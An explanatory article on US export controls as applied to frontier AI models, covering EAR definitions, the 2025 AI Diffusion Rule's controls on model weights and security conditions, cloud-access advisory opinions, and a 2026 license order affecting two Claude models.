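# Export controls on frontier AI models: model weights, cloud access and the 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

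## What an export control is and how it can apply to an AI model

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, requiring a license before any foreign person could receive two of its latest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice and disabled both models for all users worldwide.

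An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission before sending particular goods, software or knowledge abroad or, in some cases, sharing them with a foreigner at home. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS usually acts by publishing rules, but it can also tell a single company by letter that a named transaction now needs a license. Exporters call this an is-informed letter, and the June 12 order was one.

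Both Claude models are frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer. Anthropic's models are closed-weight, which means the company keeps the weights on servers it controls or approves. Customers send requests over the internet and receive outputs, an arrangement called API (application programming interface) access. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that traditional controls are based on the assumption that an item moves from one jurisdiction to another, whereas the weights of the leading closed models typically stay in the United States while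 people elsewhere use them.

### How a license requirement works

A US company that wants to send something abroad has to work out for itself whether it needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, a guide for exporters within the EAR, lists the facts that determine this: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what other activities they engage in. A developer that wants to install a model's weights in an overseas data center, for example, would have to consider each of these facts.

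The developer first checks whether the weights are "subject to the EAR". The rules cover everything located in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain enough controlled US content or are the direct product of specified US technology. They exclude the results of fundamental research and, with some exceptions, published information and software. Weights that are subject to the EAR do not necessarily need a license, but the developer has to continue with the remaining checks.

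The developer next classifies the item by finding it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For example, 5D002 covers encryption software. Companies may classify their own items or ask BIS to do it, but a company that classifies an item wrongly still needs any license that the correct entry requires. An item that is subject to the rules but not on the list gets the label EAR99.

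A listed item's entry gives the reasons it is controlled, such as national security or missile technology. A table called the Country Chart shows which reasons apply to each destination, and an X where a reason and a destination meet means that the export needs a license. This check doesn't apply to EAR99 items.

Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports based on the user and the use. Its restrictions generally apply to every item subject to the rules, listed or not, so an ordinary program can need a license because of who would use it. The June 12 order relied in part on a provision of this kind covering military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

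If any check shows that a license is required, the developer looks for a License Exception, a standing authorization for exports that meet stated conditions. If none applies, it must apply for a license or abandon the export. BIS can grant the application, often with conditions, or send a letter of intent to deny. The denial takes effect after 45 days unless the applicant gives a reason against it that BIS accepts. If no check shows that a license is required, the transaction is "no license required" and the developer may proceed, but it must keep records for five years.

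### Exports, deemed exports and foreign persons

The definitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* cover much more than goods crossing a border. The table lists them with invented examples, which all assume that the weights or code are subject to the EAR.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An item leaves the United States by shipment or transmission, in any manner | A developer in California copies weights to a server in Dublin |
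| Reexport | An item goes from one foreign country to another | The Dublin firm sends the weights on to Singapore |
| In-country transfer | The end user or end use changes within one foreign country | The Dublin firm gives the weights to a company in Cork |
| Deemed export | Someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | An Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle reads controlled source code |
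| Deemed reexport | Someone abroad releases technology or source code to a person from a third country | A Brazilian employee of the Dublin firm reads the same code |

For the two "deemed" categories, the destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so the release in Seattle counts as an export to India. Technology can be released without a file transfer, for example by showing a foreign person something that reveals it or by discussing it with them. BIS exempts some releases to employees abroad from the deemed-reexport rule if the employer and the employee meet certain conditions.

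Deemed exports cover technology and source code but exclude object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine executes. Letting a foreign colleague in Seattle inspect a model's weights can therefore be a deemed export if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies the weights as technology, but not if it classifies them as object code. In its glossary for the EAR, BIS describes software as a collection of programs and technology as information necessary for such things as developing, producing or using an item. Weights are numbers that a program reads, and they don't fit neatly into either category. The glossary entry for "Model Weights" refers to ECCN 4E091, where the E denotes technology, although Reddie notes that BIS does not currently enforce the licensing requirements under that number.

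"Foreign person" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) and people whom immigration law designates as protected individuals. Everyone else is a foreign person, as are foreign governments, international organizations and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. The text of ECRA, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, also excludes permanent residents from the term, and the bureau's page for exporters, *Deemed Exports*, states that they are exempt from the deemed-export rule.

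Some reports nonetheless said the June 12 order also shut out permanent residents. The confusion is understandable, because most readers would call a French citizen with a green card a foreign national, while the EAR treat "foreign national" as a synonym of "foreign person." Mayer Brown describes the order in terms of foreign persons, and the regulatory definition of that term excludes permanent residents.

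Sending model weights from the United States to Paris is an export even if the recipient is an American citizen, because the weights leave the country. Within the United States, a transfer of technology or software is an export only if the recipient is a foreign person. To comply, a company may therefore need to know both where a user is and what passport or residence permit the user holds.

### What a government can control

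A government that wants to keep advanced AI from someone can restrict the chips that run it, its weights, API access, or the outputs and know-how that come from using and building models. The recipient ends up with something different in each case, which determines whether anyone can take it back.

A buyer of chips can use them to train or run any model that fits on them, including future models. The seller cannot recall shipped chips, but it can refuse further sales and support, and in some cases withhold software. BIS applies the same controls to software license keys as to the hardware or software they unlock. If it imposes an export license requirement after the first sale, the requirement also covers later keys and renewals. A customer that depends on renewals is therefore easier to cut off than one that owns its machines outright.

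Weights are stored as a file, which is easy to copy. A recipient who holds a readable copy can run the model indefinitely, alter it, strip out its safeguards and pass it on. A control on weights has to work before the first unauthorized copy is made, because a later order cannot retrieve it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption of a sufficient standard and nobody intentionally stores it in certain listed countries. Supplying the key, knowing that this will lead to an unauthorized release, needs the same authorization as sending the contents. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights overseas without exporting them. That reasoning does not extend to running the model there, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them.

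A customer with API access holds only an account, a credential and the outputs it has already received. The developer can end the access within minutes, as Anthropic did to all its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 customers in June 2026. API access is therefore the easiest of the four to withdraw. It is also the hardest to fit into export law, because the foreign customer gets, in Reddie's phrase, "access to capability rather than possession of technology." Lawyers dispute whether that is an export.

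A customer whose account closes keeps the code the model wrote and still knows about the software flaws it found. The customer may also have collected enough outputs to train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Engineers who leave a laboratory keep their know-how. Export law covers only some of these outputs and know-how. Information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, so the rules do not cover a model's summary of a tax return, but they could cover detailed instructions for producing a controlled item, whether a person or a model wrote them.

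### How customers reach a closed model

Customers can get access to a model directly from its developer, through the developer's application or API. The developer then deals with the account holder directly, but it cannot establish citizenship or immigration status from a name and a payment card.

Customers can also use a model through a cloud platform that resells it, as Amazon does with Anthropic's models. Many large companies prefer this because they already keep their data with the cloud provider and pay it monthly. The platform manages the customer's account, so any check of the customer's identity depends at least partly on the platform.

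The last route is a product that a third company builds on the developer's API or on a cloud platform, such as a coding assistant, a sales tool or a legal research service. The product's user may not know which model it runs on. After the June 12 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that checking direct logins would not be enough. It advised them to trace internal tools and automated agents that call the models, as well as any aliases and fallback settings that might send a request to a restricted model unnoticed. Some integrations adopt a developer's newest model automatically, so a company could start using a controlled model without deciding to.

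Each additional company in the chain separates the developer further from the user. On the third route, the developer may see only a stream of requests under the product maker's account. Ordinary export practice allows for some distance, and under the Bureau of Industry and Security's "Know Your Customer" guidance, an exporter may generally rely on what a customer says unless it notices "red flags," such as an order that does not match the buyer's needs. The exporter may not deliberately avoid learning the truth, and BIS treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. That standard works tolerably well for judging whether a machine-tool buyer is secretly supplying a missile program. But when a requirement covers every foreign person, compliance depends on whether each user is one, and most software companies have never had a reason to record that.

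### The case for control

Governments have long used export controls to deny useful tools to a rival's armed forces and intelligence services. For an AI model, the argument depends on three premises: the model lets such a service do something it could not otherwise do, or do as quickly; the service is likely to obtain the model through the channel that the control closes; and it lacks an adequate alternative. Mayer Brown considers that the reported offensive capabilities of the two Claude models gave the Commerce Department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls it unprecedented to impose a worldwide license requirement on that ground. A danger from Chinese or Russian services justifies controls on those services and their fronts. The case for extending the controls to a hospital in Toronto also depends on the developer being unable to tell the hospital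 from a front.

Another argument for controls is that criminals and terrorists could misuse the models. A model that finds previously unknown software flaws and writes working code to exploit them could let people with modest skills carry out attacks that used to require experts. A model with strong knowledge of biology might similarly help someone trying to make a pathogen. On this argument, if developers' safeguards sometimes fail, the state should limit who can use the model. This supports an *export* control in particular only if restricting foreign persons removes a large share of the danger. That is the weakest premise, since a license requirement for foreigners does not stop American criminals. It is more plausible where the likely attackers live beyond the reach of US courts, because an American company can report a domestic offender to the police but has fewer options against a gang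 abroad.

Export controls may also protect a technical lead. This argument assumes that the United States is ahead, that being ahead brings security or economic benefits, and that foreign access would narrow the gap. The last assumption is well founded for weights, because whoever receives the file gets the result of the training without paying for it. For API access, it depends on how much a rival can learn from the model's outputs through distillation, which is an empirical question. Another assumption, often unstated, is that a rival denied access will fall behind rather than invest more heavily in its own models.

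### The case against control

One objection to export controls is that losing foreign customers may erode the lead the controls are meant to protect, because frontier models are expensive to train and developers spend part of their foreign revenue on the next one. The damage depends on how many customers leave and whether they come back. A sudden cutoff could also affect customers who kept their access, because they learn that a model they have built into their business can become unavailable without warning. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to prepare for controls on any frontier model, whichever they currently use, and to be ready to reroute their systems. Following this advice also makes it easier for a customer to leave an American supplier.

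Controls can also hurt defenders and allies. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step to either exploiting or repairing it, and the people who repair flaws work in allied countries and, as foreign employees, in American companies. This objection holds if defenders gain at least as much from the model as attackers do and the control stops more defenders than attackers. There is some reason to expect the second, since lawful users obey a license requirement while attackers can lie about who they are or use a stolen account. Telling attackers from defenders is harder with general-purpose models than with most controlled goods. As Reddie points out, one model can serve scientific research, software development, intelligence analysis and cyber operations at the same time, so it is hard to infer from the item what a buyer wants it for. In practice, developers have to judge the users instead,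 though they have commercial reasons to keep customers and no special competence in deciding which foreigners are dangerous.

An export control achieves little if its targets can get the same capability elsewhere. They might turn to a foreign developer, an American model that the control does not cover, or an open-weight model, which Reddie notes nobody can practically contain after publication. The alternative only has to be equivalent for the task in question. A freely available model that is worse in general may still be good enough to find a particular kind of software flaw, in which case the control burdens lawful users without denying attackers that capability. If the alternatives are clearly worse at the task, the control delays attackers until those models catch up. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts and on whether defenders can use the controlled model in the meantime.

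## The January 2025 rule on model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, the United States tried to control model weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most capable closed models. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 15, 2026, to meet certain security conditions. Shortly before the May deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the control on weights never operated in practice.

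BIS controlled chips and weights together because either can give a foreign government an advanced model. A model's design and code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, but a government that has only those must train its own weights, which takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. The rule required a license for these chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries.

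BIS placed no new restrictions on API access. A company in India could keep using an American model over the internet even if it could not get the weights. The June 12, 2026 order, by contrast, cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Which models the rule covered

BIS added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the "parameters" of advanced AI models, meaning any values that a model learns in training. The entry covers closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, but not collecting and curating the training data.

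A simple approximation gives the number of operations for most language models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Two of the six go into computing the model's prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table applies this to invented models trained on 40 trillion tokens.

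| Model | Training operations | Position under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters | 9.6 × 10^25 | Outside |
| 417 billion parameters | About 1.0 × 10^26 | At the threshold |
| 500 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^26 | Inside |
| 400 billion parameters, then fine-tuned with 5 × 10^24 operations | 1.01 × 10^26 | Inside |

The last row shows how a developer could cross the threshold after the main training run, with only about 5% more computing. A model's total size can also be a poor guide to the computing used to train it, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion for each token would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold, to train on the same 40 trillion tokens.

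Meta published both figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model it released in 2024. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute from public information, puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok 3, released a month after the rule, at several times 10^26. By these estimates, the threshold was above the leading models of 2023 but below at least one model of early 2025. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts. Without those counts or good evidence about the hardware used, outsiders cannot work out whether Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would fall under 4E091.

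BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because it thought a control on less heavily trained models would be ineffective. Companies already stored the weights of such models around the world, and foreign developers offered them too. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

### How open models moved the threshold

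The rule exempted open-weight models, in keeping with the EAR's general exclusion of published material. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It concluded that, for the time being, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. For example, small research groups can study the safety of an open model, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on open models.

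A second exemption covered closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would divert a closed model if a stronger one was free to download. The exemption is defined by training operations, so 4E091 does not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the best published model. Capability is judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body later renamed CAISI, was to make the assessment with the Department of Energy. Companies could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS to do it.

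The working threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If a laboratory in any country published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold for closed models would rise to that figure, and the 500-billion-parameter model in the table would no longer need a license under 4E091. A Chinese developer could thus loosen the American control by publishing a strong enough model.

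The second exemption also left open whose training methods should determine the "number needed" to match the best open model. BIS itself observed that developers of closed models have private methods that get more capability from the same computing. One developer might match the best open model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations while another needs 3 × 10^26. If assessors used the higher figure, the more efficient developer could export a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations even though it outperformed the open one.

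The rule had a separate provision for fine-tuned versions of open models, because a company that adapts an open model often keeps the result private. These versions stayed exempt if the additional training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If matching the best open model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, for example, a company could add up to 3 × 10^25 operations to an open model without losing the exemption. If it added 5 × 10^25 to an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26, the total would be 1.7 × 10^26 and the private version would fall under 4E091.

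### Who could receive the weights

The license requirement applied to every destination, including Canada and Britain. BIS removed much of it through a new License Exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for companies based in the United States and 18 allied places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These companies could receive weights at home or in most other countries if they kept them in a facility that met the security conditions. The exception did not extend to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China.

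Where the company and its ultimate parent were headquartered mattered more than where its servers were. The table shows how the rule would have treated an American developer's controlled weights in some hypothetical cases.

| Recipient | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A German company's data center in Germany | No license if the facility meets the security conditions |
| An American company's data center in Brazil | No license if the facility meets the security conditions |
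| A Brazilian company's data center in Germany | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| A German company's data center in China | License required, because the exception does not extend to China |
| An Indian engineer on the developer's permanent staff in Seattle | No license under the weights control |

In the last case, permanent regular employees of companies based in the listed places were exempt from the deemed-export rule, so a laboratory in California did not need a license for each foreign engineer who worked with its weights.

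The rule was inconsistent about how BIS would review license applications. In the introduction, BIS wrote in one place that it would presume denial for every application involving covered weights, so that all would be examined equally strictly, and in another that it would presume approval for allied destinations. The regulation itself sets a presumption of denial only for end users that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, outside the listed places. Summaries of the rule often describe three tiers of countries. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), for instance, associates the middle tier with a presumption of approval. That was the policy for chips, up to a quota, but companies from the middle tier faced a presumption of denial for weights.

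### Weights trained abroad on US chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rule to foreign-trained models because developers could otherwise have easily avoided it by training outside the United States. It did this through a new provision on the direct products of US technology. BIS treated the data center as a plant and its chips and servers as major components of that plant. If this hardware was subject to the EAR and on specified entries of the control list, any 4E091 weights it produced were also subject to the EAR. They remained so even after further training on other hardware.

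Suppose a French developer trained a closed model in Paris with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips covered by these entries. It could have sent the weights to its own data center in Brazil under the License Exception, if the site met the security conditions. But it would have needed an American license, with a presumption of denial, to give the weights to a company in Poland, even though neither company was American and the weights had never been in the United States.

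BIS believed that no developer could train a model above the threshold without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made directly with US technology. The provision therefore had a broad legal scope, but it is hard for American officials to observe a file transfer between two foreign companies. A foreign company's best reason to comply would probably have been its need to keep buying American chips.

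BIS also warned cloud providers to treat it as a red flag if a company based outside the listed places, or one of its subsidiaries, rented computing to train a model covered by 4E091. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. A provider that didn't ask risked aiding a violation.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters and the amounts of data and compute used in training, and that more compute generally improves performance when the model's architecture stays the same. Compute is also a practical measure because developers budget it before training begins, so they can predict whether the finished model will need a license. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test, and the results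 may depend on how skillfully the testers prompt it.

However, architectures soon change. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a growing number of capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The count also excludes computing after training, even though a model may solve harder problems when it works longer on each answer. It excludes data preparation too, which arguably covers the operations a larger model uses to write training examples for a smaller one. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

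General performance is also a poor guide to some dangers. The rule's introduction warns that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons. Such a model could be far smaller than a leading language model and fall well below the 10^26 threshold. A general model above the threshold might be of little use for this purpose because its developer had removed the relevant training data.

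Compute is therefore better suited to deciding which models officials should examine than to deciding who may have them. BIS used it for both when it presumed denial for recipients based outside the listed allied countries. The benchmark comparison with open models relaxed this policy slightly, but like compute, it measured general ability and could not identify a model that was dangerous in one field.

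### Theft and the security conditions

Because thieves don't apply for licenses, the license requirement could have reduced theft only indirectly, by limiting the number of places and companies that held the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that every export adds some risk, even to a trustworthy company in an allied country, and that a single theft could do lasting harm. Direct protection came from the security conditions attached to the License Exception, which BIS set out in three paragraphs of the rule.

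The first paragraph required the data center as a whole to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that handle federal agencies' most sensitive unclassified data, plus several additional controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to detect tampering with hardware and software and plan for an attempt to seize the chips.

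The paragraph on cybersecurity contained the requirements specific to AI. Operators had to keep weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used, and to log how people used the system. They also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and limit its data rate to what its legitimate purpose required. If that rate would still allow someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API secured against extraction.

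The six-month test is strict. At two bytes per parameter, the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is one terabyte. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so an interface that sends around 63 kilobytes per second, much less than an ordinary home internet connection, could leak the whole file in that time. If the attacker first compressed the weights to half a byte per parameter, which makes a model somewhat less accurate, 16 kilobytes per second would be enough. A popular chatbot sends out more text than that across all its users, so a rate limit alone cannot protect the weights. The operator also has to control what kind of data leaves.

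The third paragraph required operators to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a country in Group D:5. People who had worked for companies based in those places needed extra vetting. Operators also had to run a program to detect insider threats, because an employee with legitimate access can bypass many of the technical barriers.

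These measures resemble the recommendations in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues (2024). It described 38 ways an attacker might obtain weights and recommended keeping copies on a few monitored systems, hardening the interfaces used to access them and preparing for insider threats. It also defined five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand a priority operation by one of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought that developers would need years of work and help from national-security agencies to reach that level. BIS required certification and specific safeguards, but did not require operators to show that they could stop such an operation.

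A larger gap was that the conditions did not cover weights a developer kept on its own servers in the United States, where most of the leading closed models were. The conditions applied to exported weights and to certain foreign data centers that BIS had approved in advance to receive chips. An export rule can make foreign storage safer, but protecting the original copy requires domestic security rules or the developer's own efforts.

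### Objections and replies

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) names Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, among the companies that opposed the rule when it came out. Nvidia had a commercial interest, since the rule would have limited its sales in most of the world. By May 17, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had 67 comments on the rule's docket. Most of the public argument was about chips, so the case against the weights control has to be considered separately.

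Some allies resented being left off the list, which included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, Portugal, Greece and Austria were among those excluded. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected as soon as the United States announced the rule, arguing that selling advanced chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk. The distinction looks odd for weights stored within a single market. A German company could have stored a controlled model in Warsaw under the exception, while a Polish company in the same building would have faced a presumption of denial.

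BIS anticipated some of these complaints in the rule's introduction. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without a license requirement, and argued that only a worldwide requirement would let it check every risky transaction. Weights would be even easier to pass on than chips. BIS also argued that most AI trade would continue as before, because the control covered only the most advanced closed models and did not restrict API access.

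That reply is stronger for weights than for chips. Developers of the best closed models already guarded their weights closely, so a Polish company without a license probably could not have bought them anyway. The main exception would have been a government or company that wanted to run a frontier model on its own servers, to keep its data private or to guard against being cut off. It could still have chosen an open model, but an American model covered by 4E091 would have required a BIS license.

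After the change of administration, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, in a statement quoted in the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The weights control was complex too, with a moving threshold, a separate allowance for fine-tuning and reliance on other parts of the EAR. Jenner & Block noted, however, that the concerns behind the rule remained.

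### Non-enforcement and the delayed repeal

According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler instructed BIS officials not to enforce the rule, including the control on weights. The Commerce Department announced this in two versions of a press release. The version dated May 12, 2025, said the department had "initiated" a rescission, while the web page of May 13 said it had "announced" one. BIS had not issued the further rule that an agency normally needs to remove a rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, though many readers concluded that the rule was gone.

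In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before they take effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting them. GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on May 12, 2026, and treated the planned repeal and the refusal to enforce separately.

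GAO accepted that the repeal was only a plan and not yet subject to the act. The Commerce Department argued that the non-enforcement policy was also not final, because it only told the public how officials would use their discretion. GAO disagreed because the policy was already in force, applied to everyone covered by the rule and was not a draft awaiting comments. It concluded that the department should have submitted the policy to Congress. The department had relied on a court's test for when someone can sue over an agency's action, which GAO considered irrelevant to congressional oversight. The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had not submitted the press release or said whether it would. GAO's decision did not itself restart enforcement.

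BIS had meanwhile tried to complete the repeal. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that the bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13. According to the official description, the project would rescind "portions" of the 2025 rule and replace them with a more streamlined framework, so it is unclear whether 4E091 would have been removed. In its mid-2026 review, Miller & Chevalier found that BIS had still not formally rescinded the 2025 rule and planned to do so by September 30, the end of the fiscal year.

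As of that review, the license requirement for weights was still law, but the agency responsible had promised not to enforce it. A company that exported covered weights without a license was relying on an enforcement policy that a later official could reverse. For chips, non-enforcement brought back the narrower controls that existed before 2025, but the weights control was new in 2025 and had no earlier version to restore.

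## Cloud access before 2026 and the Remote Access Security Act

Since 2009, BIS had held that a company does not export anything by letting foreign customers use its computers over the internet, because the customers receive no goods, software or technology. It kept to this position when it left API access out of its 2025 rule. Cloud providers organized their compliance around the three advisory opinions in which BIS set out the position, which are letters answering a company's question about how the rules apply to it. Under the same reasoning, Chinese companies in the 2020s appeared to be able to rent advanced chips that they could not lawfully buy.

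### The three advisory opinions

In 2008, an unnamed company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about services that let customers store data or run programs on a provider's machines. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider does not ship or transmit a commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

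The company also asked who is responsible when a customer takes data out of the cloud and across a border. BIS answered that the provider is not normally the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a customer abroad does not fit the definition either.

BIS attached several limits to its answer. Sending customers software or unpublished instructions that they need to use the service can be an export. American providers also need a license for any service that they know will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, even if the service itself is outside the EAR. In addition, one License Exception barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using computers exported under it, even remotely. BIS said that this bar applied to cloud providers, except where a service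 drew on many machines and nobody could tell which one a user was on. So BIS could already restrict remote use in 2009, as a condition of exporting the hardware.

BIS based the opinion on the facts in the company's request and warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. The company had said it could not see which applications its customers ran. A developer that hosts its own AI model supplies the application and can read the requests, so its case differs from the one BIS considered.

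The second opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports," is dated January 11, 2011, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of *Advisory Opinions*. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explains, BIS said that a cloud provider does not need deemed-export licenses for foreign employees who maintain its systems and might see customers' controlled technology. According to the National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014), BIS reasoned that a provider who is not the exporter of a customer's data cannot be making a deemed export of it.

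If an American aerospace company stores controlled drawings in the cloud and one of the provider's administrators, an Indian citizen, opens them, the provider needs no license. The aerospace company, however, may be held responsible for a release to someone it did not hire. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) objected that the first two opinions covered few scenarios and put the burden of compliance on the user. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) also found the reasoning hard to reconcile with ordinary export law.

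The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), comes closest to the way people use AI models today. It concerns an online store whose customers use software on the seller's server without downloading it. Some of the software was encryption software that certain foreign governments could not receive without a license. BIS concluded that the seller does not export the software, because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. Foreign governments could therefore use the software on a server in the United States without a license.

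A customer of a hosted AI model also sends data to a server and receives processed data. However, BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context," without saying when. This caveat hardly matters for a program that encrypts a file, but a language model's output may count as controlled technology, which the 2014 opinion does not exempt.

Mayer Brown noted in June 2026 that all three opinions were still on the BIS website and that companies across the industry relied on them. The June 12 order departed from those opinions by treating API access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a release of technology.

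### Renting a chip that one may not buy

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train a model. A seller would need a license to ship them to China and would probably not get one. But a data center operator in Malaysia can lawfully buy the chips and rent them to the Shanghai company for 90 days. The company uploads its code and data, trains the model and downloads the weights. Under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, the operator has exported nothing, because the chips never left Malaysia.

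An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used in training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. Over 90 days, the rented chips would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on nearly 15 trillion tokens. That total is far below 10^26, so the 2025 control on weights would not have covered the resulting model.

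Renting chips through the cloud is in some ways less dangerous than selling them, because the operator can end the contract and the customer cannot take the chips apart or pass them on. But the argument for treating rental like a sale is stronger for training than for API access, because a customer who trains a model keeps the weights, while an API customer keeps only outputs.

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. The article attributes this to data centers built to serve Chinese customers and, probably, to smuggling. BIS had already said in October 2023 that it was concerned China could use rented computing to undermine the chip controls, and that it was still considering a response (quoted in Mondaq's *Throwing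 Away The Toaster*, 2025).

The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule partly addressed this by warning cloud providers about customers who train models covered by 4E091, but BIS stopped enforcing the rule that May. At the same time, BIS published a policy statement on providers that train models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS treated such training as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training still had no license requirement of its own.

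### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The department relied on the president's emergency powers over international commerce instead of ECRA, so it did not have to claim that computing services are exports. The proposal implemented Donald Trump's January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of American servers and Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

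Each provider would have needed a written program for determining which customers were foreign or had foreign owners. It would have had to verify those customers' identities and collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to run similar programs, and the American provider would have had to drop resellers that did not. Some of the burden would have fallen on domestic customers too, because a provider cannot know who is foreign until it checks.

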